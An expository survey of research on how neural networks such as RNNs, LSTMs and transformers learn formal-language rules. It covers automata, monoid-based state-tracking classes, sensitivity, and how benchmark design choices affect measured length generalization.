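# What Formal Language Learning Experiments Reveal About Out-of-Distribution Rule Following

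## Rules as formal languages, and what out of distribution means

A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet, defined by an exact rule for which strings belong. Linguists and computer scientists have studied formal languages since the 1950s, mainly to compare the power of grammars and of computing machines. Machine learning researchers train a neural network on strings that obey a known rule, then test whether it still follows the rule on strings unlike any in training, usually much longer ones.

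Formal languages are useful for studying rule following because a short program can check every answer. With ordinary text, it is often unclear whether a model has followed a rule, and *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is also not obvious which inputs count as out of distribution. Both questions have exact answers in a formal language, but it leaves out most of the irregularity of natural language.

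### Languages and the machines that recognize them

Fitch and Friederici (2012) define the basic terms in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*. An alphabet is a finite set of indivisible symbols, a string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and a language is any set of such strings. For example, the strings over the alphabet {0, 1} with an even number of 1s form a language that includes 0110 but not 0111. This rule is called parity, and it comes up often in research on neural networks.

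An automaton is an abstract machine that reads a string and accepts or rejects it. It recognizes a language if it accepts every string in the language and no others. The simplest kind is the finite-state automaton. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) defines it by five items: a finite set of states, an alphabet, a function that gives the next state from the current state and symbol, a starting state, and a set of accepting states. Parity needs only two states, "even" and "odd", for strings of any length. The machine starts in "even", switches state on every 1 and stays in the same state on every 0. The languages that finite-state automata recognize are called regular languages.

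The language aⁿbⁿ consists of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. No finite-state automaton recognizes it. Suppose one with k states did. Among the runs of one a, two a's, and so on up to k + 1, two runs of different lengths i and j must leave the machine in the same state, because there are more runs than states. If i b's follow each run, the machine must accept both strings or reject both. But i a's followed by i b's is in the language and j a's followed by i b's is not, so the machine is wrong about one of them.

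Adding a stack solves this problem by giving the automaton more memory. A stack is a pile of symbols in which only the top one is accessible, and Fitch and Friederici compare it to a pile of cafeteria trays. The machine can add a symbol for each a, remove one for each b, and accept if the stack empties exactly when the string ends. Finite-state automata with a stack are called pushdown automata, and they recognize the context-free languages.

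A stack, in turn, is not enough to recognize the language ww, in which a string is followed by an exact copy of itself, as in abbabb. To check the copy, the machine must read the oldest symbol first, but that symbol is at the bottom of the stack. A stack does work for palindromes, whose second half reverses the first. Checking a copy calls for a tape, a row of cells that the machine can move along, read and rewrite in any order. If the tape's length is bounded in proportion to the input, the machine can recognize the context-sensitive languages. With an unbounded tape, it is a Turing machine, which can compute anything computable. These classes form the Chomsky hierarchy, named after the linguist Noam Chomsky, in which each class contains the one before it. The regular class has finer divisions.

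The distinctions between these language classes depend on strings having no maximum length. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) note in their survey of the theory, *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, that any cap on length makes every language finite and collapses many of the classes into one. For example, a finite-state automaton with about a hundred states can handle aⁿbⁿ up to n = 50. The classes differ in how much more memory they require as strings get longer, so the natural way to find out which kind of solution a network has learned is to test it on longer strings.

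### The networks

A recurrent neural network reads one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The update is hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the current symbol, hₜ is the new state and f is the same function at every step. Anything the network retains about the past must be in the hidden state. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with an added memory cell and three gates. *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages* (Ackerman and Cybenko, 2020) describes the gates as controlling how much of a new value enters the cell, how much of the old value stays, and how much the cell affects the output.

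A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, uses attention instead of carrying a hidden state from position to position. At each position, attention computes a weighted average of vectors from across the context, giving more weight to those that better match a query. Attention alone ignores order, so transformers usually add a positional encoding, a signal that depends on a symbol's position in the string. The original transformer used sines and cosines of the position number.

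Linear recurrent networks, which include state space models such as Mamba, are a compromise between the two designs. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) writes their update as Hₜ = A(xₜ)Hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ), where the current symbol selects a matrix A, which multiplies the old state, and a term B, which adds new information. Because there is no nonlinear function between steps, hardware can combine the steps in groups and process a long string in parallel, which an ordinary recurrent network does not allow. But according to *M²RNN* (2026), Merrill and colleagues showed in 2024 that common linear designs can express less than nonlinear ones.

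Results about what an architecture can express are easy to confuse with results about what it can learn. An architecture can express a rule if some setting of its weights computes the rule, and it can learn the rule if training finds such a setting. Strobl and colleagues call expressivity a prerequisite for trainability. A theorem that a network cannot express a rule therefore also rules out learning it, provided the theorem's assumptions hold for real networks. But training may not find the right weights even when a theorem shows that they exist.

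What a recurrent network can compute depends on the assumptions about its precision and running time. Early theory established that simple recurrent networks can imitate any Turing machine, but it allowed them unlimited numerical precision and time. Ackerman and Cybenko report that with finite precision and a running time proportional to the input length, the same networks can recognize only the regular languages, the bottom level of the hierarchy. Training can limit them further. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts weights in small steps and does not search the whole space of settings, so Delétang and colleagues warn that a network that is universal in theory may not be universal in practice.

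Parity is the standard example of the gap between what transformers can recognize in principle and what they learn. *Evaluating Transformer's Ability to Learn Mildly Context-Sensitive Languages* (2023) summarizes experiments in which transformers had trouble learning periodic regular languages, where membership depends on a count modulo some number. Chiang and Cholak had shown in 2022 that a simple modification lets a transformer recognize such languages in principle. Strobl and colleagues cite a failure to learn parity on strings of only 2 to 50 symbols to argue that results about unbounded length are relevant in practice.

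### Three ways to leave the training distribution

An input is out of distribution if it has zero or negligible probability under the distribution that produced the training data. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) assigns every string a probability and counts it as part of the language if that probability is above zero. But most experiments draw their training strings from only part of the language, so a string can follow the rule and still be outside the training distribution.

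The most common out-of-distribution test uses longer strings. The experimenter trains a network on strings of up to N symbols, then tests it on strings much longer than N. A network that remains correct on the longer strings shows length generalization.

Inputs can also be out of distribution because they combine familiar symbols in new ways, even if they are no longer than the training inputs. *What they do when in doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020) gives a clear example. Each input symbol aᵢ translates to an output symbol bᵢ, and the word "thrice" in front of aᵢ means that the output is bᵢbᵢbᵢ. The training data included every symbol on its own but only some of the symbols with "thrice", and the networks were tested on "thrice" with the remaining symbols. After training with 36 "thrice" examples, 82% of the transformers gave a single bᵢ for every new pairing, as though "thrice" were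 absent, and none gave bᵢbᵢbᵢ every time. By contrast, 75% of the convolutional networks, which process a sequence through small sliding windows, gave bᵢbᵢbᵢ for every new pairing.

Finally, a prompt can break a rule before the model has produced anything. The prompt bbaab cannot begin any string of aⁿbⁿ, because it has an a after a b. A model can still make the numbers of a's and b's equal by adding one more a. Mészáros and colleagues call this rule extrapolation: the model continues to obey one rule of a language after the prompt has violated another.

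These departures differ in whether the rule determines the right answer. It does for a longer string or a new pairing. But when the prompt already breaks the rule, no completion is in the language, so someone has to decide which part of the rule the output should still follow.

### Why a perfect fit leaves the question open

Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. Delétang and colleagues give the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which can continue in infinitely many ways. Kharitonov and Chaabouni ask what f(4) is if f(3) = 6. The answer is 6 if f is constant, 7 if f adds three, and 8 if f doubles. For formal languages, E. Mark Gold proved decades ago that no learner can identify every regular language from positive examples alone, even with an endless supply of them (*Language Generation*, 2025). Roughly, a learner that settles on an infinite language after finitely many examples may be wrong,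 because the true language could be a finite one containing just those strings, but a learner that always guesses the finite language will never identify the infinite one.

One might hope that probabilities get round this. A language model does not guess a set of strings; it estimates how likely each next symbol is, and with enough data that estimate could in principle become perfect. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that even a perfect estimate would not be enough. Their argument rests on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of the distance from the true distribution p to the model's distribution q. Training by next-symbol prediction reduces exactly this quantity. One can write it as a sum over every prefix s and every possible next symbol x:

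KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) · p(x | s) · log [ p(x | s) / q(x | s) ]

The contribution of each prefix s is multiplied by p(s), the probability that a training string begins with s. If p(s) is zero, the prefix contributes nothing, whatever q predicts next.

Reizinger and colleagues apply this to aⁿbⁿ, which they split into two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. To make the sum concrete, suppose that training strings have n = 1 with probability 1/2, and that the probability halves each time n increases by 1.

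| Prefix | Probability in training | Correct next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | a or b, equally likely |
| aa | 1/2 | a or b, equally likely |
| ab | 1/2 | end of string |
| aab | 1/4 | b |
| aba | 0 | undefined |
| abaa | 0 | undefined |

A wrong prediction after aab increases the loss on a quarter of all training strings, but a prediction after abaa has no effect on the loss because that prefix never occurs in training. One model might continue with bb and stop, which gives abaabb, with three of each symbol, and so keeps the counting rule. Another might stop at abaa, with three a's and one b. A third might print a's indefinitely. If all three match p on every prefix that does occur, all three have a divergence of zero. A larger training set or a held-out test set will not distinguish them, because both come from the same distribution, so the behaviour after abaa is statistically non-identifiable.

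Reizinger and colleagues also showed that training can produce such models. They trained small transformers on aⁿbⁿ strings of up to 256 symbols and gave them illegal prompts of eight symbols. Averaged over 20 random seeds, the completed strings had equal counts of a and b 43.7% of the time, with individual runs between 34% and 63%. They then trained two more versions with an extra penalty that applied only to illegal prompts. The version pushed towards unequal counts produced equal counts 0% of the time, and the version pushed towards equal counts did so 83% of the time. Validation loss, the usual measure of fit on held-out data, was 0.0215 for the ordinary models, 0.0223 for those pushed towards unequal counts and 0.0199 for those pushed towards equal counts. These losses are close but not identical, so the proof depends on the algebra, but the losses alone would not reveal the 83-point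 gap.

The same gap exists for strings that are too long. If training strings stop at 256 symbols, a run of 129 a's has probability zero, because its shortest legal completion has 258 symbols. Without a length limit, the probability is positive but quickly becomes negligible as the run grows. Under the halving distribution above, only one string in about 537 million begins with 30 a's. A model could mishandle all of those strings and its loss would barely change.

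This matters for models trained on ordinary text, where few prompts are impossible but many are very rare. Reizinger and colleagues prove a version for rare prompts, using in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They take a distribution that has this ability and swap the two most likely answers only on prompts that contain n worked examples. The divergence between the original and altered distributions is at most a constant times the probability of such a prompt, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. So for any tolerance, however small, a large enough n gives a model that fits the data to within that tolerance and still answers those prompts wrongly. The correct distribution is the unique optimum here, but real training stops before reaching it.

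### Inductive bias decides

In the table above, a model could behave in any way after abaa. A real network is more constrained because it uses the same weights for every prefix, so training on legal strings also determines what it does on illegal ones. The result depends on the network's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one of the many rules that fit its training data. Delétang and colleagues name the architecture, the training method and the distribution of the initial weights as sources of this bias.

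Kharitonov and Chaabouni isolated the effect of architecture by training networks on a single example, which mapped a run of l a's to a run of l b's. The example fits two rules, one that outputs as many b's as there are a's and one that always outputs l b's. They repeated the training with 100 random seeds and tested the networks on inputs up to ten symbols shorter or longer. With l = 40, every LSTM without attention followed the first rule. More than 97% of transformers followed the second at every value of l they tried.

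Even there, the learned rule also depended on l, the length of the training input. At l = 20 only 7% of those LSTMs counted perfectly, and at l = 10 none did. When the single example paired l a's with 2l b's, 94% of them doubled the input length at l = 20, while 95% added ten at l = 10. These results establish that identical data can yield different rules in different architectures, but they come from one-layer networks in an artificial setting and should not be used to infer how a large model behaves.

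Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, propose a reason why recurrence should favour rules that carry over to new lengths. A recurrent network can use only its hidden state to keep track of earlier symbols, which pushes it to learn to update that state as each symbol arrives. For parity, the update flips a two-valued state on each 1, and the same update works for strings of any length. A transformer has the whole context available at every position and can recompute the answer from scratch, so it doesn't have to learn the one-step update. It can learn unrelated methods for strings of length eight and length nine.

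They tested this by counting how many examples each network needed. On parity with strings of up to 20 symbols and only the final answer as a training signal, an LSTM needed 64 examples, while a six-layer transformer did not learn the task even with the largest training set they tried. For addition modulo 5, they added up the examples needed to learn each length separately and divided that total by the number needed to learn all the lengths together. A ratio well above 1 means that training on one length helps with others. Transformers scored about 1 or below, and 0.28 when they had to write out the running totals after reading the input, which means that mixing lengths made learning harder. LSTMs scored well above 1 when they gave only the final answer or reported each total as they read. The networks with high ratios were also the ones that stayed correct on strings longer than any in training.

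An LSTM loses this advantage, though, when it has to read the entire input before writing the running totals. Its ratio falls to about 1 and it no longer generalizes to longer strings, probably because a single hidden state cannot hold the whole input for a second pass.

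## Classifying a rule by the memory it needs

A rule's difficulty for a neural network depends much less on how many states its automaton has than on how each input symbol can change the state. A symbol may set a value permanently, overwrite it, advance a count or rearrange several values at once. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), which introduces the StateBench benchmark, uses this idea to sort finite-state rules into four nested classes: r-trivial, aperiodic, soluble and general finite.

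### From a sentence to an automaton

Turning a plain-language rule into an automaton starts with working out what a reader must remember about the input so far to judge whatever comes next. Each possible content of that memory becomes a state. Two input prefixes can share a state only if every continuation would get the same verdict after both.

Take the log of a door with an alarm, and the rule "the door must not open while the alarm is on". Someone checking the log must remember whether the alarm is on and whether a violation has already happened. Three states are enough: "off", "on" and "violated". The automaton starts in "off" and accepts any log that does not end in "violated". Each event determines the next state:

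| Current state | Trigger | Reset | Toggle | Open door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | on | off | on | off |
| on | on | off | off | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

The wording and the three states are the same in every case, but the rule's class depends on which of these events can occur. If the alarm has a trigger but no reset, the automaton never returns to a state it has left, and the rule is r-trivial. With a trigger and a reset, the alarm can go on and off repeatedly, but each event determines the setting regardless of the previous one, so the rule is aperiodic. If the alarm has only a toggle button, the checker must track whether the number of presses so far is odd or even, and the rule is soluble.

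For an example of a general finite rule, suppose one of five guards holds the key, the log records each time two guards swap whatever they carry, and the door may open only while guard 1 has the key. The checker must track who holds the key after every swap.

### Monoids and the three smallest building blocks

Each symbol an automaton reads has an effect, which is a function from states to states. A string's effect is the result of applying its symbols' effects in order. The set of all these effects, together with "no change", is the automaton's monoid. In general, a monoid is a set with an associative operation and an identity element. Here the operation is applying one effect after another, and the identity is "no change".

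The infinitely many possible strings have only finitely many effects. For example, any number of presses of a toggle button either leaves the alarm as it was or switches it. Tracking the state amounts to combining a long sequence of effects into one, which algebraists call the word problem of the monoid.

A multiplication table gives the result of every pair of effects. In the tables below, the row is the first effect and the column is the second. Some papers use the opposite order, which swaps rows and columns.

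The one-way latch is the alarm with a trigger and no reset. It records whether something has ever happened.

| | keep | set |
|---|---|---|
| **keep** | keep | set |
| **set** | set | set |

The flip-flop stores one value, which every write replaces. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the smallest monoid in which the order of effects matters and some effects cannot be undone.

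| | keep | write 0 | write 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **keep** | keep | write 0 | write 1 |
| **write 0** | write 0 | write 0 | write 1 |
| **write 1** | write 1 | write 0 | write 1 |

Addition modulo 2 is the monoid of parity.

| | keep | toggle |
|---|---|---|
| **keep** | keep | toggle |
| **toggle** | toggle | keep |

In the flip-flop table, each "write" column has the same entry in every row, because a write erases whatever came before it. In the table for addition modulo 2, every row contains "keep", so a further input can always undo the effect of earlier inputs. A monoid in which every effect can be undone is called a group.

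### The Krohn–Rhodes theorem and the four classes

Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that a cascade of basic machines can simulate any finite-state automaton. Each machine reads the input and the current states of only the machines before it. Every machine is either a flip-flop or a simple group, which is a group that cannot be broken down into smaller ones. The theorem resembles the factorization of whole numbers into primes, except that an automaton can have several different decompositions.

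For example, suppose the alarm has both a toggle and a reset. A modulo-2 counter can record whether the number of toggles is odd or even, ignoring resets. At each reset, a flip-flop copies the counter's current value. The alarm is on exactly when the counter differs from the stored copy. One counter followed by one flip-flop can therefore track the alarm, although neither could alone.

The four classes differ in which building blocks the cascade may contain. The StateBench paper matches each of them to an operation on variables in a program:

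| Class | Building blocks | Operation in a program | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | latches | define a constant: `let x = 4` | Has a occurred? |
| aperiodic | flip-flops | reassign a variable: `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | Was the latest write 0 or 1? |
| soluble | flip-flops and addition modulo primes | increment a variable: `x = x + 3` | Is the number of a's even? |
| general finite | flip-flops and any finite simple groups | swap variables: `(x, y) = (y, x)` | Which of five guards has the key? |

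Each class contains the one above it. For instance, a latch is a flip-flop that only writes 1. The increment must wrap around at some maximum value, because a variable that could grow without limit would need infinitely many states.

A rule is aperiodic exactly when, for every effect x, there is some n with xⁿ = xⁿ⁺¹. In other words, after enough repetitions of any string, one more repetition changes nothing. A toggle fails this test because its powers alternate forever. The test applies to the smallest automaton for the rule, since an automaton with redundant states can contain cycles that the rule does not require.

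Languages that look similar can need different kinds of memory. The language (ab)\* consists of ab repeated any number of times, and (aa)\* of aa repeated any number of times. Both contain only strings of even length, but (ab)\* does not require counting. A flip-flop can store the previous symbol while a latch records whether any symbol has followed itself. If the flip-flop starts as though it had just read a b, the string is in the language when the latch is unset and the stored symbol is b. No such local check works for (aa)\*, because every symbol is the same, so the automaton has to count modulo 2.

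The line between soluble and general finite is harder to see. A rule can be soluble even when the order of events matters. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) describes a position on a circular track with two commands, "advance" and "reverse direction". Changing the order of the commands changes the outcome, but the rule is soluble because a modulo-2 counter can hold the direction and another modular counter the position. Rules that swap items stop being soluble only when there are at least five items, because the 24 rearrangements of four items decompose into modular counters but the 120 rearrangements of five do not. StateBench builds its "general finite" tasks from swaps among 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables, so the versions with two and four variables are still soluble.

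### Sensitivity

Sensitivity measures how much an answer depends on individual symbols. For a yes-or-no rule on strings built from two symbols, *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) defines the sensitivity at one string as the number of positions where changing the symbol changes the answer. The average sensitivity at length n is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ strings of that length.

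For parity, changing any symbol switches the count between even and odd, so every string of length n has sensitivity n, and the average is also n.

The rule "has a occurred", on strings of a's and b's, has three cases:

- The single string with no a has sensitivity n, because changing any b to an a changes the answer.
- Each of the n strings with exactly one a has sensitivity 1, because only changing that a matters.
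- All other strings have sensitivity 0, because at least one a remains after any single change.

The total is n + n, so the average is 2n/2ⁿ, or n/2ⁿ⁻¹. The table compares the two rules with two more of Hahn and Rofin's examples, at odd lengths so that a majority always exists:

| Rule | Growth with length n | n = 11 | n = 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | n | 11 | 21 |
| Which symbol is in the majority? | proportional to √n | 2.7 | 3.7 |
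| What is the first symbol? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has a occurred? | n/2ⁿ⁻¹ | 0.01 | 0.00002 |

Average sensitivity can hide extreme cases. For the rule "has a occurred", a string of only b's has the maximum sensitivity, but such a string is very rare among random strings.

Parity is so sensitive because a toggle never merges two states. If two strings differ only in one early symbol, the automaton is in different states after that symbol, and the states still differ at the end. A write to a flip-flop maps both states to the same one, which erases any earlier difference. The final value therefore depends only on the last write and any keeps after it. If "keep", "write 0" and "write 1" are equally likely, that is about 1.5 positions on average, however long the string is.

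Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, extend this contrast to all regular languages. They separate these languages by whether they belong to AC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with fixed depth and polynomial size. Every aperiodic rule is in AC⁰, and the average sensitivity of a regular language in this class grows no faster than some power of log n. A regular language outside AC⁰ always contains a modular counter. They prove this by finding two blocks of equal length, u and v, such that the membership of suitable strings made of these blocks depends on the number of u's modulo some k. Replacing one block with the other changes the count, which makes the language highly sensitive.

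The StateBench paper instead divides rules into aperiodic and periodic. The two divisions coincide when the alphabet includes a symbol that leaves the state unchanged, but they can differ otherwise. For example, "the string has even length" is a periodic rule because its automaton toggles on every symbol, but its sensitivity is zero because replacing one symbol with another does not change the length.

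StateBench's data fit the theory. The benchmark measures sensitivity, the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final output. Median sensitivity was 0.08 for both r-trivial and aperiodic samples, 0.76 for soluble ones and 0.75 for general finite ones. Sensitivity therefore separates the lower two classes from the upper two, but not the classes within either pair.

They also measured samples of ordinary Python code, found peaks at very low and very high sensitivity, and inferred that periodic state tracking is important for understanding code. That inference is weaker, because a short program that defines two constants and returns their sum is sensitive at every step but involves no periodic tracking. The theorem concerns how sensitivity grows with length, which a single short program cannot show.

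### Why the Chomsky hierarchy predicts difficulty poorly

Parity is at the lowest level of the Chomsky hierarchy, yet transformers struggle to learn it and older recurrent networks do not. Hahn and Rofin attribute the transformers' difficulty to parity's high sensitivity.

The language aⁿbⁿcⁿ, with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order, is two levels higher. It is context-sensitive but not context-free, because a stack that removes one a for each b is empty when the c's begin. But the rule is simple. Checking the order of the symbols is r-trivial, because the string passes from a's to b's to c's and never goes back. The only other step is to compare the three counts, which doesn't depend on the positions of individual symbols.

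Attention is well suited to this kind of counting because a transformer that gives equal weight to every position obtains the proportion of each symbol in the string, and equal proportions mean equal counts. Majority also requires an unbounded count, so it is not a regular language, and Hahn and Rofin list it among the rules that transformers extend well to longer strings. By contrast, parity depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even, which changes with every additional 1 even when the proportions barely change.

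The amount of memory does not predict difficulty for transformers either. Parity needs one bit at any length, while counting to n needs about log₂ n bits, or roughly 20 for a million symbols.

The four classes of state tracking improve on the Chomsky hierarchy by dividing up the regular languages, which the hierarchy puts on one level. But they cover only rules with finite memory. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* that unbounded counting corresponds to an infinite monoid, the integers under addition, which the Krohn–Rhodes theorem does not cover. Transformers can length-generalize on some rules that use unbounded counts, but not on the flip-flop, one of the theorem's basic units.

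Transformers can generalize differently on similar rules, even within one class. Yang and colleagues compare (ab|bbaa)\*, whose strings are built from the blocks ab and bbaa, with (ab|aabb)\*, which uses ab and aabb. Both languages are aperiodic and have small automata of nearly the same shape. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150, and length generalization differed sharply between the two languages. They explain the difference with C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting and comparison.

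## Designing the test: two large studies and what their choices change

Measured length generalization depends on the design of the test as well as on the network and the rule. Delétang and colleagues trained transformers to write a string out twice, then tested them on longer strings. The best transformer got 52.8% of the symbols right, close to guessing, when it had to produce the whole output at once, but 100% when it wrote one symbol at a time and could read what it had already written.

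Anyone designing such a test has to decide what the network does with each string, how long the strings are, where the strings that break the rule come from, how to score the answers and which training runs to report. Delétang and colleagues made these decisions in 2022 for a benchmark of 15 tasks. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) made most of them differently in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*. They tested many of the same rules, and some of their results were the opposite of the earlier ones.

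### What the network does with a string

The most direct test of whether a network recognizes a language is to show it strings and ask whether each one belongs. Training for this test requires strings that break the rule as well as strings that follow it. Delétang and colleagues avoided this format because there is no general way to construct a sufficient finite set of negative examples. A yes-or-no label also gives the network only one bit to learn from, however long the string is.

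Language models train by predicting the next symbol, which requires no negative examples. But the correct probabilities can depend on string length. Delétang and colleagues give the example of palindromes over a and b. If every palindrome has two symbols, only a can follow an initial a. If every palindrome has three, a and b are equally likely to come next. Training on one length does not determine the probabilities for another, so a network's wrong prediction on a longer string may not mean that it failed to learn the rule. Some experimenters avoid this problem by testing only whether the network predicts which symbols are allowed next. Others score only the positions where the rule allows a single symbol, such as everything after the first b in aⁿbⁿ.

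Delétang and colleagues chose string-to-string tasks, in which the network reads an input and writes an output. In their Reverse String task, the input 011 requires the output 110. Each output symbol has one right answer at every length, and the experimenter needs no negative examples. Such a task's level in the Chomsky hierarchy depends on the kind of machine needed to convert the input to the output. The inputs and outputs of Reverse String can be any binary strings, which form a regular language, but a machine needs a stack to reverse them.

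### Fifteen tasks and 20,910 models

Four of the 15 tasks are regular, four need a stack, and seven are context-sensitive. Delétang and colleagues compared a simple recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, a transformer and two RNNs with an external memory, either a stack (Stack-RNN) or a tape (Tape-RNN). At each training step they drew a length between 1 and 40 and generated 128 new strings of that length. They trained each network for a million steps, or 128 million strings, and then tested it on strings of length 41 to 500.

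The score is the percentage of output symbols the network got right, averaged over all the test lengths. Each architecture's reported score comes from its best run, and 90% or more counts as success. The table gives the scores for seven of the tasks. In Even Pairs, the network must determine whether the first and last symbols of a string are equal. In Cycle Navigation, it must find the final position after a series of steps around a ring of five places. In Bucket Sort, it must sort a string of digits from 0 to 4.

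| Task | Level | Chance | RNN | LSTM | Transformer | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | regular | 50 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Even Pairs | regular | 50 | 100 | 100 | 96.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Cycle Navigation | regular | 20 | 100 | 100 | 61.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse String | needs a stack | 50 | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Duplicate String | context-sensitive | 50 | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 |
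| Binary Addition | context-sensitive | 50 | 50.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 100 |
| Bucket Sort | context-sensitive | 20 | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

The simple RNN and its two extensions roughly followed the hierarchy. The RNN solved only the four regular tasks, the version with a stack solved three more, and the version with a tape solved another four. No network solved binary multiplication, square roots or equations with an unknown. The LSTM and the transformer fit the hierarchy less well. The transformer failed three of the four regular tasks but passed Bucket Sort, which is context-sensitive but requires only counting how often each digit occurs.

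Delétang and colleagues used about a third of their 20,910 models to test whether larger transformers or more training would help. On parity, scores stayed between 49.9% and 52.0% for networks of 5 to 25 layers trained for up to ten million steps. They concluded that the Chomsky hierarchy puts a hard limit on what scaling can achieve. This is too strong as a general claim, because they varied scale within only one training procedure and concede that much longer training or different settings might succeed. But their results do show that more data from the same short lengths need not help.

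The range of training lengths mattered more in one of their experiments. The Stack-RNN failed to extend Reverse String to longer inputs when every training string had fewer than 10 symbols, but succeeded when they trained it on strings of up to 40. They suspect the network memorized the answers for such short strings.

They also looked inside the trained networks. For an RNN trained on parity, they plotted the hidden states in two dimensions and found four clusters, one for each combination of the running result and the last symbol read. Parity needs only two states, but the network was still clearly working like a finite-state automaton. On Reverse String, the Stack-RNN pushed each symbol onto its stack until the input ended, then removed them one at a time. On parity, it never pushed anything and relied on the RNN alone.

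The transformer that scored 61.9% on Cycle Navigation had learned a less reliable method, an approximation that gets worse as strings get longer. It spread its attention evenly over the string, which gave it the proportion of each kind of step but not the number. On strings of 20 symbols, its final activations formed five separate clusters, one for each position on the ring. On longer strings, the clusters moved closer together and eventually mixed. Researchers could not have identified this approximation from the scores alone.

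### Testing recognition directly

Butoi and colleagues object that the Chomsky hierarchy classifies sets of strings by the machines that recognize them. String-to-string tasks provide evidence about a similar hierarchy of functions, which theorists understand less well. They changed the experiments rather than the theoretical claims, turning most of the earlier tasks into languages. Reverse String, for instance, became Marked Reversal, whose strings consist of a binary string, the marker # and the same binary string reversed, as in 011#110.

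The FLaRe (Formal Language Recognition) benchmark has 18 languages. The networks were five-layer RNNs, LSTMs and transformers with about 64,000 parameters each. For each language, they trained on a fixed set of 10,000 strings of at most 40 symbols and were tested on 5,010 strings of up to 500 symbols. About half the strings in each set were in the language, so a network that guessed would score about 50%.

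They tested inductive bias and expressivity separately. During training, they used performance on a validation set to decide when to lower the learning rate, when to stop and which version of the network to keep. For inductive bias, the validation strings had at most 40 symbols, so validation did not favour networks that worked on longer strings. They reported the mean of 10 runs. For expressivity, the validation strings had up to 80 symbols, and they reported the best of 40 runs.

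| Language | Transformer, mean | RNN, mean | LSTM, mean | Transformer, best | RNN, best | LSTM, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even Pairs | 99 | 60 | 83 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity | 56 | 71 | 90 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Cycle Navigation | 84 | 93 | 90 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Brackets, two types, depth up to 3 | 70 | 95 | 91 | 82 | 100 | 98 |
| Majority | 97 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Marked Reversal | 64 | 70 | 74 | 87 | 95 | 95 |
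| Marked Copy | 63 | 76 | 69 | 86 | 95 | 95 |
| Bucket Sort | 63 | 84 | 69 | 88 | 96 | 83 |

Recurrent networks did better than transformers on most of the languages. No architecture reached 100% except on regular languages and Majority, and the transformer's best score on Majority was 99.6% before rounding. Halving or doubling the number of parameters usually made little difference.

A high score in the expressivity test is good evidence that some setting of the weights works, but a low score is weak evidence that none does. For example, Yao and colleagues proved in 2021 that a transformer can recognize nested brackets up to a fixed depth, yet the best of 40 trained transformers scored only 82% on the bracket language.

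Butoi and colleagues also varied what the networks had to predict during training. Some learned only to accept or reject strings, while others also predicted the next symbol, the set of allowed next symbols, or both. The extra tasks had no consistent effect across languages, but they made a large difference on some. On Even Pairs, none of the 20 RNNs trained only to accept or reject scored above 52%, while some of those also trained to predict the allowed next symbols scored 100%.

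### Where the wrong strings come from

The difficulty of a recognition test depends heavily on the negative examples. Random strings are often too easy to reject. In Marked Reversal, for example, a random string of 200 symbols almost never contains exactly one #, so a network can reject it without comparing the two halves.

Butoi and colleagues used random strings for half of their negative examples. They made the other half by taking a correct string and inserting, replacing or deleting symbols at random. Half of these strings received one edit, a quarter two, an eighth three, and so on. A program checked each result and discarded any that still followed the rule. This method works for any language if a program can generate correct strings and test whether a given string is correct, although it becomes impractical if nearly every string follows the rule.

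Even these negatives leave room for shortcuts. From the editing procedure, one can work out roughly what a crude check would score on long strings of Marked Copy, which have the form u#u:

| Check | Edited strings it wrongly accepts | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one # | 57% | 86% |
| Exactly one #, and odd length | 20% | 95% |

Neither check compares the two halves of the string, but both score high overall because edited strings make up only a quarter of the test and the checks classify nearly all the others correctly.

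The networks achieved these same scores. The best transformer scored 86% on Marked Copy, and the best RNN and LSTM scored 95%. Similar checks apply to three other languages, Marked Reversal, Missing Duplicate and Odds First, on which the best transformers scored 86% or 87% and the best recurrent networks between 94% and 96%. This match means that a score of 95% is no evidence that a network had learned to copy or reverse, though it does not prove that the networks used these checks. It would make sense for transformers to miss the second check, because checking whether a length is odd is a parity problem.

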